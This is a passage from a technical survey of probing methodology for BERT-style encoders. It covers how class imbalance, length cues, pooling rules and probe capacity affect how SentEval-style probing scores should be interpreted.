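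Class weights change the training instead of the score. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, use the common formula

w = N / (K × n),

where N is the number of training examples, K is the number of classes and n is the number of examples in the class. An error on an example then counts w times. If the 10,000 sentences were training data, the weights would be 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 2.86 and 3.64, and each class would carry a total weight of 2,000. For a sentence with entities, the answer 1 is now no better than 2, 3, or 4 or more, so accidents of the sample decide which one the fitted probe prefers. If it prefers "4 or more", accuracy on the natural data is 55.5% instead of 75%. Training on downsampled data creates the same tie, and also discards 72.5% of the sentences.

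The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Score | Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or "4 or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, natural mix | 50.0 | 75.0 | 55.5 |
| Accuracy, 550 per class | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Balanced accuracy, either set | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Macro-F1, natural mix | 13.3 | 33.3 | 24.0 |
| Macro-F1, 550 per class | 6.7 | 28.0 | 28.0 |

The probes in the last two columns extract exactly the same information, but only the scores that are unaffected by the natural mix are equal for both. The other scores differ because the probability of a label, given a vector, depends on both how typical the vector is of that label and how common the label is. Balancing the training data makes all labels equally common. In a linear probe fitted by logistic regression, this mostly changes the constants b, and adding the logarithm of each class's natural frequency to its constant approximately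 reverses the change.

Balanced accuracy still does not show which classes fail. A probe that labelled 40% of every class correctly would also score 40%, although its vectors would carry some information about all five counts. Per-class recall or a confusion matrix distinguishes the two cases. A rank correlation would not have revealed the problem either. Spearman's correlation between the 0-or-1 predictions and the true classes is 0.94 on the natural data, because half the sentences tie at zero and the probe separates them perfectly from the rest. On the downsampled data it is 0.71.

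The choice of score also affects how large the loss from fine-tuning appears. If a probe could recover the exact class from an encoder's vectors before fine-tuning, but only whether the count was zero afterwards, accuracy on the natural data would fall by 25 points and balanced accuracy by 60.

### Finding the right floor

Bei and colleagues' data show how a weighted probe can be compared with the wrong baseline. They labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or other, and trained a linear probe on BERT's vectors for them. It reached 94% accuracy, against 47% for a control probe trained on random vectors. But "other" makes up 70.1% of the data, so always predicting it would beat the control by 23 points. The control scores low because the class weights make it less likely to predict the most common label.

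Macro-F1 gives a fairer comparison, 0.78 against 0.20, and still supports their conclusion that the vectors carry information about the categories. But a single example in a small category can noticeably change the average. Causality has only eight test examples, of which the probe found six. Finding one more or one fewer would change the average recall of 0.83 by 2.5 points. Causality had a weight of 41.89 in training, but this only multiplied the influence of its 17 training examples.

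*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) has a similar problem in a task where a language model decides whether to speak up in a conversation. Speaking is right in about 13% of cases, so a classifier that always predicts silence is about 87% accurate. The paper evaluates its probes mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and doesn't depend on the class mix or the cut-off between the two answers.

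Mendi and Bent used balanced accuracy for a second probe with five classes. Its theoretical floor is 20%, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%, which they took as the effective floor for their result of 50.6%. Measuring the floor is safer than calculating it, because small test sets and repeated choices between layers can raise it above the theoretical value.

### How balanced the SentEval sets are

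Conneau and colleagues' baselines show that their sets are only roughly balanced, although they write that all of them are balanced. The table compares an even split with the majority baseline and the length-only classifier.

| Task | Classes | Even split | Majority baseline | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 6 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 100 |
| TreeDepth | 8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| WC | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
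| TopConst | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Tense | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.5 |

Eger and colleagues list the ratio of the largest class to the smallest in the same English data. For TreeDepth it is 2.2 to 1, which fits the baseline if the smallest class holds about 8% of the sentences. For SentLen they give 1 to 1, which does not fit, because if one of six classes holds 20%, the other five average 16% and the ratio must be at least 1.25 to 1. They also give 1 to 1 for WC, though its baseline of 0.5% is five times the share each class would hold if all were the same size.

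The two papers may have counted different splits. The released files contain a label for every sentence, so anyone using the tasks can count the labels in each split and report the baseline for the test set. This is more useful than repeating that the data are balanced.

The difference hardly matters for an encoder that scores 80% on SentLen, but it matters more when scores are low. The word-count classifier's 24.1% on TreeDepth is 11.6 points above an even split but only 6.2 points above the majority baseline.

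### Length as a cue in balanced data

Balancing makes the labels equally common, but sentences with different labels can still differ in length. In TopConst, the twenty classes are equally common, yet a classifier given only sentence length scores 9.3%, almost twice the 5% baseline.

Balancing can even make length a more useful predictor. In the entity example, suppose that 10% of sentences with no entity are long, say more than 20 words, and that this share rises to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in the other four classes. These shares are invented, but longer sentences do have more room for entities. In the natural data, 0 is the most common label among short sentences and at least tied for most common among long ones. A classifier given only whether a sentence is long therefore can't do better than always predicting 0, which scores 50%, the same as the majority baseline.

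After downsampling to 550 per class, the best answer for long sentences is "4 or more", which is right for 440 of them, and the best answer for short sentences is 0, which is right for 495. The classifier now scores 34%, 14 points above the 20% baseline. Length gave no advantage in the natural data because 0 was the best answer for long sentences too, but downsampling removed most of the sentences with a count of 0.

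SV-Dist labels must be partly predictable from sentence length, because a verb 13 words away from its subject needs a sentence of at least 14 words. Eger and colleagues list the English version as balanced, so about a fifth of its sentences are in the top bin and have at least 14 words. An encoder could do fairly well on the task by representing sentence length and nothing about subjects or verbs.

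Designers have to control length and label together to remove the length cue. Conneau and colleagues did this for TreeDepth with what they call a structured sampling procedure. They do not give the steps, but the general method is to sort sentences into cells by length and depth, then sample so that every length has the same mix of depths and length gives no information about depth. The length-only classifier barely beats the majority baseline on TreeDepth, so the sampling removed the cue, at least for anything a linear classifier can learn from length alone.

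Such sampling discards a lot of data. In the entity example, only 110 sentences with four or more entities are short. Taking 110 short and 110 long sentences from each class balances the short/long split, but leaves only 1,100 of the 10,000 sentences. Lengths would still differ within the long group, and narrower length bands would shrink the smallest cells further. Short sentences with deep trees are scarce too, and the designers needed them both to fill the small classes and to break the link with length, which may be why TreeDepth is less balanced than most of the other tasks.

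Controlled data also contain an unusual selection of sentences. The 22-token example with a depth of 5 is essentially a long list, and a set with no correlation between length and depth needs many such sentences. A score on such a set shows whether a probe can predict depth when length is uninformative, but it doesn't measure how well the probe would do on ordinary text.

Sentence length can distort comparisons of probe accuracy before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change how easily a probe reads length from the vectors. If length becomes harder to read, accuracy on an entity task that doesn't control for length may fall even though the vectors carry as much information about entities as before. A length-only baseline shows how much of the score could come from length, and calculating accuracy separately for short and long sentences shows whether the probe detects anything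 else.

### Does imbalance change the ranking of encoders?

Eger and colleagues tested whether the class mix affects conclusions about encoders. They used four binary tasks: BShift, SubjNum, Voice (whether the sentence contains a passive) and SV-Agree (whether subject and verb agree). They trained logistic regression probes on 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples with class ratios of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, then correlated the encoders' scores with those from balanced data. A high correlation means that encoders that do well in one setting also do well in the other.

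The correlation was typically 0.6 to 0.8 for BShift and SV-Agree and zero for SubjNum and Voice. It was also slightly lower at 1 to 10 than at 1 to 5.

In the main text, Eger and colleagues describe class balance as "less critical" than training-set size and choice of classifier, the main subjects of their study, and they left it out of the full search partly to save computation. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they conclude that results from the uneven settings do not correlate strongly with those from the balanced one, and say they therefore kept their later datasets as uniform as possible. The appendix seems the better guide, since the ranking was not preserved at all in two of the four tasks.

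The study compares only seven encoders, and its main analysis sets any correlation with a p-value above 0.2 to zero. With seven encoders, that removes every correlation weaker than about 0.55. If the same rule applied here, the reported zeros may include moderate correlations, and the gap between the two pairs of tasks may be smaller than it looks.

Some of their datasets in other languages fall short of their own standard for class balance. The Turkish sets for SubjNum and Voice have class ratios of 5 to 1 and 6 to 1. In English, the encoder rankings on these two tasks changed under a 1 to 5 imbalance, so the Turkish results are weak evidence that encoders rank differently in Turkish. The majority baselines are about 83% and 86%, compared with 50% for the balanced English sets.

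### Regrouped, translated and rebalanced labels

Later studies have changed the SentEval labels to suit their own data, which affects what their scores can be compared with. Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2023), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, applied six of the tasks to a story that people had listened to in a brain scanner. They wanted to remove one property at a time from BERT's vectors without affecting the others, but some labels from different tasks often occurred together, so they regrouped sentence length (with cut points at about 5 and 8 words) and tree depth (up to 5, 6–7, and 8 or more) into three classes each.

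The new classes are still uneven. Oota and colleagues report chance levels of 42.8% for length and 50.4% for depth, where an even split would give 33.3%. BERT's layers score 76% to 79% on depth, which can't be compared with scores on the original eight classes. The length classes are also much coarser at the top. Every SentEval sentence of 9 to 28 words would fall into the highest class, so losing all information about length differences within that range would not affect a probe's score.

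In the same study, Oota and colleagues trained their probes on the balanced SentEval sets and tested them on the story, a natural text. They give a chance level of 83.2% for subject number in the story. After they removed subject number from the vectors, accuracy averaged 51.8%. A probe trained on balanced labels should score about 50% when the vectors carry no information about the label, whatever the mix in the test set, so this result is consistent with successful removal. Comparing it with 83.2% would make the probe appear to perform far below chance.

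Translation can change the number of tokens in a sentence, so an English sentence at the top of one length bin may belong in the next bin once it is in French. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* translated SentEval sentences into French and Chinese and recomputed the length labels from token counts in the new language, using suitable tokenization. Relabeling does not restore the original class balance, and depth and length may no longer be uncorrelated in the translated TreeDepth data. The study reports macro-averaged precision, recall and F1 alongside accuracy. These metrics address the class imbalance but not a possible correlation between depth and length.

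In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) balanced only the training data. Each of their 78 tasks is to predict whether a molecule contains a certain substructure, and some substructures are rare. They downsampled the training sets and compared macro-F1 on the uneven test sets with a majority baseline. In preliminary experiments, downsampling improved the results substantially, presumably because a probe trained on very uneven data can do well by nearly always predicting "absent".

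On a natural test set, however, macro-F1 can make a good probe look poor. The rarest substructures they kept could occur in as few as 200 of 20,000 test molecules. A probe that labelled 90% of each class correctly would find 180 of the 200 but also produce 1,980 false positives. Its balanced accuracy would be 90%, while its macro-F1 would be 0.55, hardly better than the 0.50 from always answering "absent". Differences in macro-F1 between substructures may therefore reflect how common the substructures are, although comparing two models on the same substructure avoids this.

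Mendi and Bent saw a related effect when they fine-tuned a language model, rather than a probe, on their task of when to speak. Positive examples always made up about 13% of the test data. As their share of the training data rose from 13% to 38% to 50%, macro-F1 fell from 0.455 to 0.372 to 0.357. AUROC was 0.66 for the model trained on the 50% mix and 0.637 for the original model, so the fine-tuned model still ranked the cases about equally well and mainly predicted "speak" too often. The mismatch between training and test proportions cannot explain the whole drop in macro-F1, because the original model scored 0.536 and even training on the matching 13% mix lowered it.

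The same shift can distort a probing comparison. If a researcher trains one probe on natural data before fine-tuning and another on balanced data afterwards, macro-F1 can fall even though the encoder's vectors have not changed. Training both probes on the same class mix removes that difference. Balanced accuracy or AUROC on the same test sentences then helps show whether any remaining drop comes from the vectors or only from the cut-off between labels.

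## How token vectors become one input: first-token, mean and attention pooling

The probe needs one vector per sentence, so a researcher has to choose a pooling rule that reduces the encoder's hidden states, such as the six for "The dogs barked.", to a single vector. Any information the rule discards will look as if the encoder never had it. The choice of rule may explain why Ravishankar and colleagues and Mikhailov and colleagues got such different WC scores from BERT.

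### The rules

In the table, h_1 to h_n are the hidden states of one sentence at one layer, markers included, and r is the pooled vector.

| Pooling rule | Pooled vector |
|---|---|
| First-token | r = h_1 |
| Last-token | r = h_n |
| Mean | r = (h_1 + … + h_n) / n |
| Max | each number in r is the largest value at that place in any of h_1 to h_n |
| Attention | r = a_1h_1 + … + a_nh_n, where a_i = exp(q·h_i) / (exp(q·h_1) + … + exp(q·h_n)) |
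| Sum | r = h_1 + … + h_n |

First-token pooling uses the state of BERT's front marker, [CLS]. Of BERT's two pre-training objectives, only predicting whether two passages were consecutive relied directly on this state. Fine-tuning for classification also relies on it, so it may change differently from the other tokens' states. Mosbach and colleagues also used mean pooling in their comparisons before and after fine-tuning. Last-token pooling suits text-generating models, but BERT's last token is the separator.

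When the probe is linear, averaging the token vectors and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines mean pooling in the second way. The individual scores also show how much each token contributed.

Max pooling has no such equivalence, and the name covers two procedures. The version in the table, from Conneau and colleagues' BiLSTM-max, takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the name for scoring every token and keeping the highest score. If two tokens have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the probe adds the two numbers, the first procedure produces the vector (1, 1), which scores 2, while the second gives a score of 1.

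In attention pooling, the probe learns the weights through a query q, a vector of the same size as a hidden state. The score of token i is the dot product q·h_i, and the softmax in the table turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the score is 3 for "barked" and 0 for the other five tokens. Since exp(3) is about 20 and exp(0) is 1, "barked" gets 80% of the weight and each of the others gets 4%. In a 30-token sentence, the same scores would give the verb only 41%, so the weight of the verb's state in r depends on sentence length.

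The query q and the classifier train together on the labels while the encoder stays frozen. *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the scores by √d, where d is the hidden-state size, so that the softmax is less likely to put nearly all the weight on one token. It also starts q close to zero, which makes the initial weights almost equal. Mean pooling is the special case q = 0. When q has a very large norm, one token gets nearly all the weight.

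A multi-head version has several queries, q_1 to q_M, each with its own weights and pooled vector. The classifier takes all M vectors, joined end to end, as input. One head could then give more weight to the subject and another to the verb. For yes/no labels, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) writes the probe as a sum over heads, where head m contributes the weighted average of v_m·h_i for a learned vector v_m. This is equivalent to a linear classifier on the joined vectors. The paper's own version first passes every hidden state through a small network.

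### From spans to whole texts

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses learned pooling to probe parts of sentences, a method it calls edge probing. The probe predicts the label of a span, such as *verb phrase* for "is a global brand". It applies a learned projection to the hidden states, takes a softmax-weighted average within the span, and passes the result to a two-layer classifier. The pooling step comes from Lee and colleagues (2017). Tokens outside the span get no weight, so any information the probe gets about the rest of the sentence must come through the encoder. Some tasks, such as labelling the relation between two words, use two spans, and the classifier takes both pooled vectors as input.

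The attention probes of 2025 and 2026 pool over the whole text instead of a given span. Kramár and colleagues credit the single-head form to Kantamneni and colleagues and to McKenzie and colleagues, and the multi-head form to Shabalin and Belrose, all in 2025. Similar methods appeared earlier in image research. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) lists a 2021 pooling method with the same single-query formula and a 2024 probe that amounts to a whole transformer block.

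A score means something different when the probe isn't given the span. In edge probing, the researcher specifies where the verb phrase is. An attention-pooled probe has to use the hidden states to select the relevant tokens, so it succeeds only if those states encode both the property and which tokens are relevant.

### One name, very different sizes

An "attention-pooled" probe can have either one learned query or a complete self-attention layer of its own. The table gives the number of trainable parameters for 768-dimensional hidden states and a task with eight classes, such as TreeDepth.

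| What the probe trains | Pooling parameters | Total with linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only (first-token, last-token, mean or max) | 0 | 6,152 |
| One query | 768 | 6,920 |
| Eight queries, vectors joined | 6,144 | 55,304 |
| Twelve queries and a value matrix | 599,040 | 605,192 |
| Self-attention layer, then mean | 2,362,368 | 2,368,520 |
| Transformer block, then mean | 7,087,872 | 7,094,024 |

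The linear classifier has 8 × 768 weights and eight constants. Joining eight vectors multiplies the number of weights by eight, which accounts for most of the increase in that row. A value matrix is a learned 768 × 768 transformation of the hidden states. *Attention, Please!* proposes a design in which each query pools a different slice of the transformed states, so the joined vector still has 768 numbers. A self-attention layer has four matrices of that size, each with 768 constants, and a BERT-style transformer block adds a feed-forward network and normalisation.

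The self-attention layer has about 384 times as many parameters as the linear classifier, and it can also compare every token with every other and compute new vectors from the pairs, whereas a single query scores each token separately and then averages the encoder's states unchanged. On BShift, the probe has to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. A single query can succeed only if the encoder's states already show that something is wrong. A self-attention layer could learn which words usually precede which and detect the swap itself, as long as the states carry word identity and position.

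Even with a single query, an attention-pooling probe is not linear in the hidden states, because its attention weights also depend on those states. If the probe recovers a property, the property is linearly decodable from a vector pooled with a query trained on the labels. This is a weaker claim than linear decodability from the mean or the first token, so reports should name the pooling rule.

### Why an average cannot count

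Mean pooling and attention pooling both produce weighted averages, which makes count labels harder to predict. If every hidden state of a sentence occurred twice, the mean would stay the same because the sum and the number of tokens would both double. Attention pooling would also produce the same vector, because the softmax denominator would double and each copy would get half the original weight. Max pooling would not change either, since a copy cannot exceed the original.

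Now take a probing task that asks for the number of names in a text. Assume that each name is one token, and that one coordinate of the hidden states is 1 for names and 0 for everything else. A text with 3 names in 12 tokens and one with 6 names in 24 tokens both have a mean of 0.25 on that coordinate. A query does not help. If it gives names a score of β and other tokens 0, the coordinate for k names in n tokens becomes

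k·exp(β) / (k·exp(β) + n − k),

which depends only on the proportion of names. With β = 2, it is 0.71 for both texts. A larger β moves the value towards 1 as soon as there is any name, which is useful for detecting whether a text has names but not for counting them.

In a real encoder, doubling a text's length does not produce exact duplicates of its token vectors, because position and context change them, so the argument applies only to the pooling rule. Averaging discards the token count, which can be recovered only if the vectors contain information about length or position.

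Even then, a linear probe may fail. If one coordinate of r holds the proportion k/n and another holds the length n, the count k is their product, which a linear probe can't compute because it only takes weighted sums. It would succeed if the coordinates held log(k/n) and log n, since these add up to log k. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to approximate the product.

BERT's [CLS] marker can also help a pooled vector preserve information about length and counts. The marker occurs exactly once in every sentence, so its share of the tokens falls as the sentence gets longer. Under mean pooling, a coordinate that is 1 only at the marker averages 1/n for a sentence of n tokens. Under attention pooling, a query can give equally high scores to the marker and the names, and low scores to everything else. A coordinate that is 1 only at names then approaches k/(k + 1) for k names, which is 0.75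 for three names and 0.86 for six. A linear probe can divide that range into bins, though the steps shrink quickly, from 0.5 between no names and one to about 0.02 between six and seven. Including or leaving out the markers can therefore affect the result of a count task.

Ordinary text has similar cues, which would explain why averaged word vectors did far better than the baseline on SentLen even though they contain no position information. One likely cue is the final full stop, which makes up a smaller share of a long sentence. Another is that averages over many words vary less than averages over few.

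Length is even easier to recover if the token states keep a trace of BERT's position vectors, as they may. Suppose one coordinate holds the token's position, from 1 to n. A query with 3 on that coordinate and 0 elsewhere gives each token about 20 times the weight of the one before it. The last token then gets about 95% of the weight, and the pooled coordinate is about n − 0.05. Mean pooling would give (n + 1)/2, which also identifies the length in this idealised case. Attention pooling has the advantage when only the last token carries the information. In BERT, the query only has to match the separator, which always comes last, and r becomes nearly the separator's state. A high SentLen score from such a probe shows that the encoder keeps track of each token's position, which is a weaker finding than that it represents the sentence's length.

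Sum pooling leaves out the division by n, so the name coordinate becomes 3 and 6, and a linear probe can read the count directly. The encoder only needs to mark each name, because summing the marks gives the count. Any coordinate with a constant value of 1 likewise adds up to n, so even an encoder with random weights could score 100% on SentLen if its states had such a direction. The same thing can happen by accident if software pads every sentence to a fixed length with zero vectors and divides by that length instead of the true one.

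Dropping the softmax is not enough to make counting possible. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, tried weighting each state by q·h_i and dividing by the number of tokens. The weights need not add up to 1, but because of the division, duplicating every state leaves the result unchanged. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe covariance pooling, which averages products of learned projections over the tokens so that the probe can detect which features occur together. Duplicating every state leaves this average unchanged too.

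### What comparisons of pooling rules have found

Learned pooling brings the largest gains with image encoders, which divide a picture into patches and produce one vector for each. *Attention, Please!* compares ordinary linear probing with its own learned pooling method, a multi-query probe, on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The multi-query probe improved accuracy for every encoder, by between 0.4 and 24.3 percentage points. Encoders whose training already optimised one vector for the whole image gained little. The base-size version of MAE, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden patches, rose from 67.7% to 75.6%, and the image generator DiT rose from 32.7% to 57.0%.

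These results matter for BERT because predicting hidden words resembles reconstructing hidden patches, and neither objective requires the encoder to collect information in one place. The choice of rule also changed the ranking of encoders. With linear probing, MAE scored 67.7%, while BYOL, an encoder trained to produce a single image vector, scored 74.3%. With the learned rule, MAE was slightly ahead, at 75.6% to 75.1%. Fine-tuning could likewise appear to remove a property if it only moved the information to tokens that the pooling rule captures less well.

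For MAE, the same study reports 66.7% accuracy with mean pooling, 71.7% with one learned query, and 75.1% with twelve queries and a value matrix. Adding only a value matrix to mean pooling raised accuracy to 68.0%. A linear classifier can already compute anything it could compute after a linear transformation, so those 1.3 points must come from differences in training. Differences of about a point between pooling rules are therefore weak evidence about where an encoder stores information.

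EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* reports a similar effect on text. An eight-head attention probe always beat mean-pooled probes trained with the same optimiser, AdamW. Mean-pooled probes did better when trained with LBFGS, so overall the attention probe beat them most of the time but not always. A poorly trained baseline can thus make learned pooling look more useful than it is.

Zeng and colleagues tested an attention probe with a single query on models that answer questions about pictures. The probe had to predict whether the model's answer was right. It had a higher AUROC than a last-token probe with the same type of classifier in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, AUROC rose from 81.9 to 84.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but the gain shrank to 0.1 points when Zeng and colleagues replaced the pictures with written captions. The benefit in that test therefore came almost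 entirely from the image input.

In another control, they enlarged the classifier on the last-token state from about 1 million to 30 million parameters, and it did about as well as the attention probe on all three datasets they tried. The attention probe's gain therefore does not prove that information was missing from the last token.

| Probe (AUROC × 100) | MMMU | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
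| Last token | 76.6 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| Last token, larger classifier | 78.7 | 83.9 | 86.1 |
| Attention pooling | 78.4 | 84.1 | 86.1 |

The attention probe needed only a few thousand extra parameters to reach that result, so learned pooling was by far the more efficient option. The comparison is slightly flawed because the attention probe pools states from one layer below the one the last-token probe uses.

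Finke and colleagues trained small language models on synthetic children's stories, then trained probes on about 250,000 stories to predict labels such as topic and theme. Learned pooling with a softmax did poorly and often fixed on a single token. Mean pooling also did poorly, probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens. Weighted pooling without a softmax did best by far. A story's theme is spread over many sentences, and the stories average 225 words, so a rule that reads one token discards most of the evidence. Such a rule would do less harm on Tense, where one verb determines the label.

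In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that attention pooling had a consistently and much lower AUROC than mean pooling on imbalanced labels. Their probes predicted whether another model would label a response unsafe, which was the rarer label, and each dataset had 600 training prompts. They suggest that a probe with few positive examples gets little training signal about which tokens matter. Class weights helped attention pooling considerably, though they had not helped mean-pooled probes overall. Stronger regularisation helped a little more, but attention pooling still did worse than mean pooling overall.

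Bakker and Louizos got this result after replacing each hidden state with its distances to 600 reference examples. On ordinary hidden states, the two pooling rules performed about equally well, so the result does not show that attention pooling fails on rare labels in general. For a probing task with a few rare counts, their experiments are still a reason to try class weights before concluding that learned pooling does not work.

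The best fixed pooling rule depends on the property and the layer. Sadeghi and Becker compared rules in three language models, using probes for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. Mean pooling scored 0.007 to 0.016 lower in AUROC than the last token for truth. It scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher for sentiment, though none of these gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review. Keeping the highest token score was worse in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10, but this rule was at a disadvantage because they had fitted the probe only to last tokens and then applied it to every token.

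Zeng and colleagues found that the better pooling rule can change between layers of the same model. At layer 4, the mean over text tokens had an AUROC of 67.3 and the last token 64.2. At layer 24, the last token was better, at 82.0 to 76.4. The shape of a plot of accuracy by layer can therefore depend on the pooling rule. EleutherAI likewise found mean pooling better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

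*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) also finds no clearly best pooling rule. It tests whether vectors distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones, using the difference between the two classes' average vectors as the probe. On one dataset, pooling only the question's tokens or the last 5 or 10 tokens was often as good as using the last token, and sometimes slightly better. On the other dataset, these alternatives were less stable and often worse.

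Pooling rules can also differ in calibration, which accuracy and AUROC do not measure. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answers would turn out right. Attention and covariance probes separated right from wrong answers equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident, while the covariance probes' probabilities were much closer to the actual success rates. This difference affects any measure that uses the probe's probabilities instead of only its answers.

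### Finding information or doing part of the task

There are good reasons to prefer a learned query to mean pooling. If the tense is clear from the vector for "barked", the encoder has made it available, and a probe that misses it because averaging dilutes it with five other tokens underestimates the encoder. The query adds only 768 parameters and can combine tokens only by taking a weighted average.

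Finding the right token can be a large part of the task, and in attention pooling the probe's query can learn to do it. On SubjNum, an encoder's first layers might show that "dogs" is a plural noun, which is little more than a fact about the word. If the query learns to give high weight to nouns that look like subjects, the probe will do well even though no single encoder state represents the sentence as having a plural subject. WC is simpler still, since the query can learn to favour the 1,000 target words and ignore the rest, which is a keyword search that needs only the encoder's word vectors.

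Under either interpretation, a successful attention-pooled probe shows that it can recover the number of the subject from this layer. It doesn't show that the encoder builds a sentence vector containing that information. That claim needs a first-token, last-token or mean-pooled probe.

Tenney and colleagues used a lexical baseline to measure how well pooling and a classifier can do without context. They trained the same type of probe, with its learned pooling, on BERT's input embeddings, which are the same for a word piece in every sentence. For phrase labels, this baseline reached an F1 score of 68.4, compared with 86.7 for a probe on a learned mix of BERT-base's layers. For named-entity types, the scores were 90.9 and 96.2, so the words alone were enough for most of the performance on that task.

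As a related control, Finke and colleagues replaced all the trained weights in their story models with random ones and trained new probes. These probes kept only about 40% of the relative accuracy, so the rest depended on what the models had learned in training.

Three further checks separate the contribution of the query from that of the states.

The simplest test of learned attention weights is to replace them with uniform ones. *Attention, Please!* does this for one query at a time, without retraining, and measures how far accuracy falls. Accuracy fell more for queries that concentrated on the object in the picture. For a sentence probe, a researcher should also retrain the classifier on the uniform average, because a classifier fitted to one kind of vector may do badly on another even if the information is there. The retrained version is a mean-pooled linear probe, and the difference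 in accuracy between it and the attention-pooled probe is the benefit of learned pooling.

To test whether the particular attention weights matter, the researcher can fix the query q at random values and train only the classifier. The random query should have the same norm as the trained one, because a query with a small norm gives nearly the same result as mean pooling, and one with a large norm puts nearly all the weight on a single token. If several random queries do almost as well as the trained one, the gain came from having uneven weights rather than from locating the relevant tokens.

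To test how much the whole probe can fit by chance, the researcher permutes the training labels, trains the query and the classifier from scratch, and scores the result on real test labels. Test accuracy should fall to about the majority baseline, or to a somewhat higher floor, as in Mendi and Bent's study. High training accuracy on shuffled labels shows that the probe can memorise them. Control tasks and selectivity measure this capacity more systematically.

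The query in attention pooling adds uncertainty to comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because the probe can learn to weight different tokens in different runs. Mean-pooled logistic regression with the usual regularisation avoids this because it has a single best solution. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains each attention probe from three random starts and averages the scores. To tell whether a one-point drop is real, a researcher needs several runs for each encoder and the spread of scores across those runs.

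Equal accuracy before and after fine-tuning can also hide a change in which tokens make a property available. Suppose the query gives most of its weight to the main verb before fine-tuning on film reviews and to [CLS] afterwards, and Tense accuracy stays at 89%. An attention-pooled probe can still recover tense at that layer, but the encoder now makes it available at a different token. A mean-pooled probe might show a small difference and a first-token probe a large gain. Applying the old query to the new states and training a new classifier would show whether the verb still carries the information. Comparing the average weights on verbs, markers and other tokens in each encoder would show where the weight moved, though a high weight alone does not prove that a token supplied the answer.

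## Probe capacity: control tasks, choice of classifier and training-set size

Probe capacity is how complex a mapping from vectors to labels the probe can learn. It depends on the type of probe, the number of labelled sentences it is trained on, and regularisation, which limits the probe's weights. For an attention-pooled probe, the pooling weights also count towards capacity. Very high capacity makes it hard to defend premise 3, that the accuracy comes from the vector and not from the probe, but a probe with very low capacity may miss information that the vector contains.

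Conneau and colleagues were more concerned that a probe would miss information in the vector. They wanted training sets large enough for multilayer probes, which have at least one hidden layer between the vector and the labels, in case an encoder stores a property non-linearly. Suppose two numbers in a vector are each 0 or 1, and the main verb is in the past tense when exactly one of them is 1. The vector determines the tense, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with a small hidden layer can classify all four.

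Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector preserves the whole sentence in some form, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, an encoder might only store the words in order, and a large enough probe could learn to parse them. A high score on TreeDepth would then come from the probe's parsing.

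### Linear and multilayer probes on the SentEval tasks

Conneau and colleagues ran their SentEval tests with a multilayer probe and repeated them with logistic regression, a linear probe, so the two can be compared directly. The multilayer probe had 50, 100 or 200 hidden units, whichever did best on the validation set. With 200 units, a BERT-base vector as input and the eight TreeDepth classes as output, such a probe has 155,408 trainable parameters, about 25 times as many as a linear one.

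Each cell in the table gives the linear probe's accuracy, then the multilayer probe's, both in per cent. WC is missing because Conneau and colleagues reported only logistic regression for it, which was consistently better with the task's 1,000 classes.

| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained BiLSTM-max | BiLSTM-max trained on French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 54.8 → 66.6 | 66.2 → 73.3 | 79.3 → 80.1 |
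| TreeDepth | 32.3 → 37.1 | 43.1 → 46.2 | 45.7 → 51.7 |
| TopConst | 63.1 → 68.1 | 68.8 → 71.8 | 80.5 → 81.9 |
| BShift | 50.8 → 50.8 | 70.3 → 70.6 | 71.2 → 73.7 |
| Tense | 87.8 → 89.1 | 88.7 → 89.2 | 87.8 → 89.5 |
| SubjNum | 81.9 → 82.1 | 84.6 → 85.8 | 88.1 → 90.3 |
| ObjNum | 79.3 → 79.8 | 81.7 → 81.9 | 86.3 → 89.1 |
| SOMO | 50.3 → 54.2 | 73.0 → 73.3 | 69.9 → 73.2 |
| CoordInv | 52.7 → 54.8 | 69.1 → 68.3 | 71.8 → 75.4 |

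For the translation encoder, the multilayer probe adds 6.0 points on TreeDepth but only 1.7 on Tense. Conneau and colleagues concluded that a linear probe can extract most of the properties. They noted that gains exceeded three points only on TreeDepth, SOMO and CoordInv, which arguably require the most nuanced linguistic knowledge.

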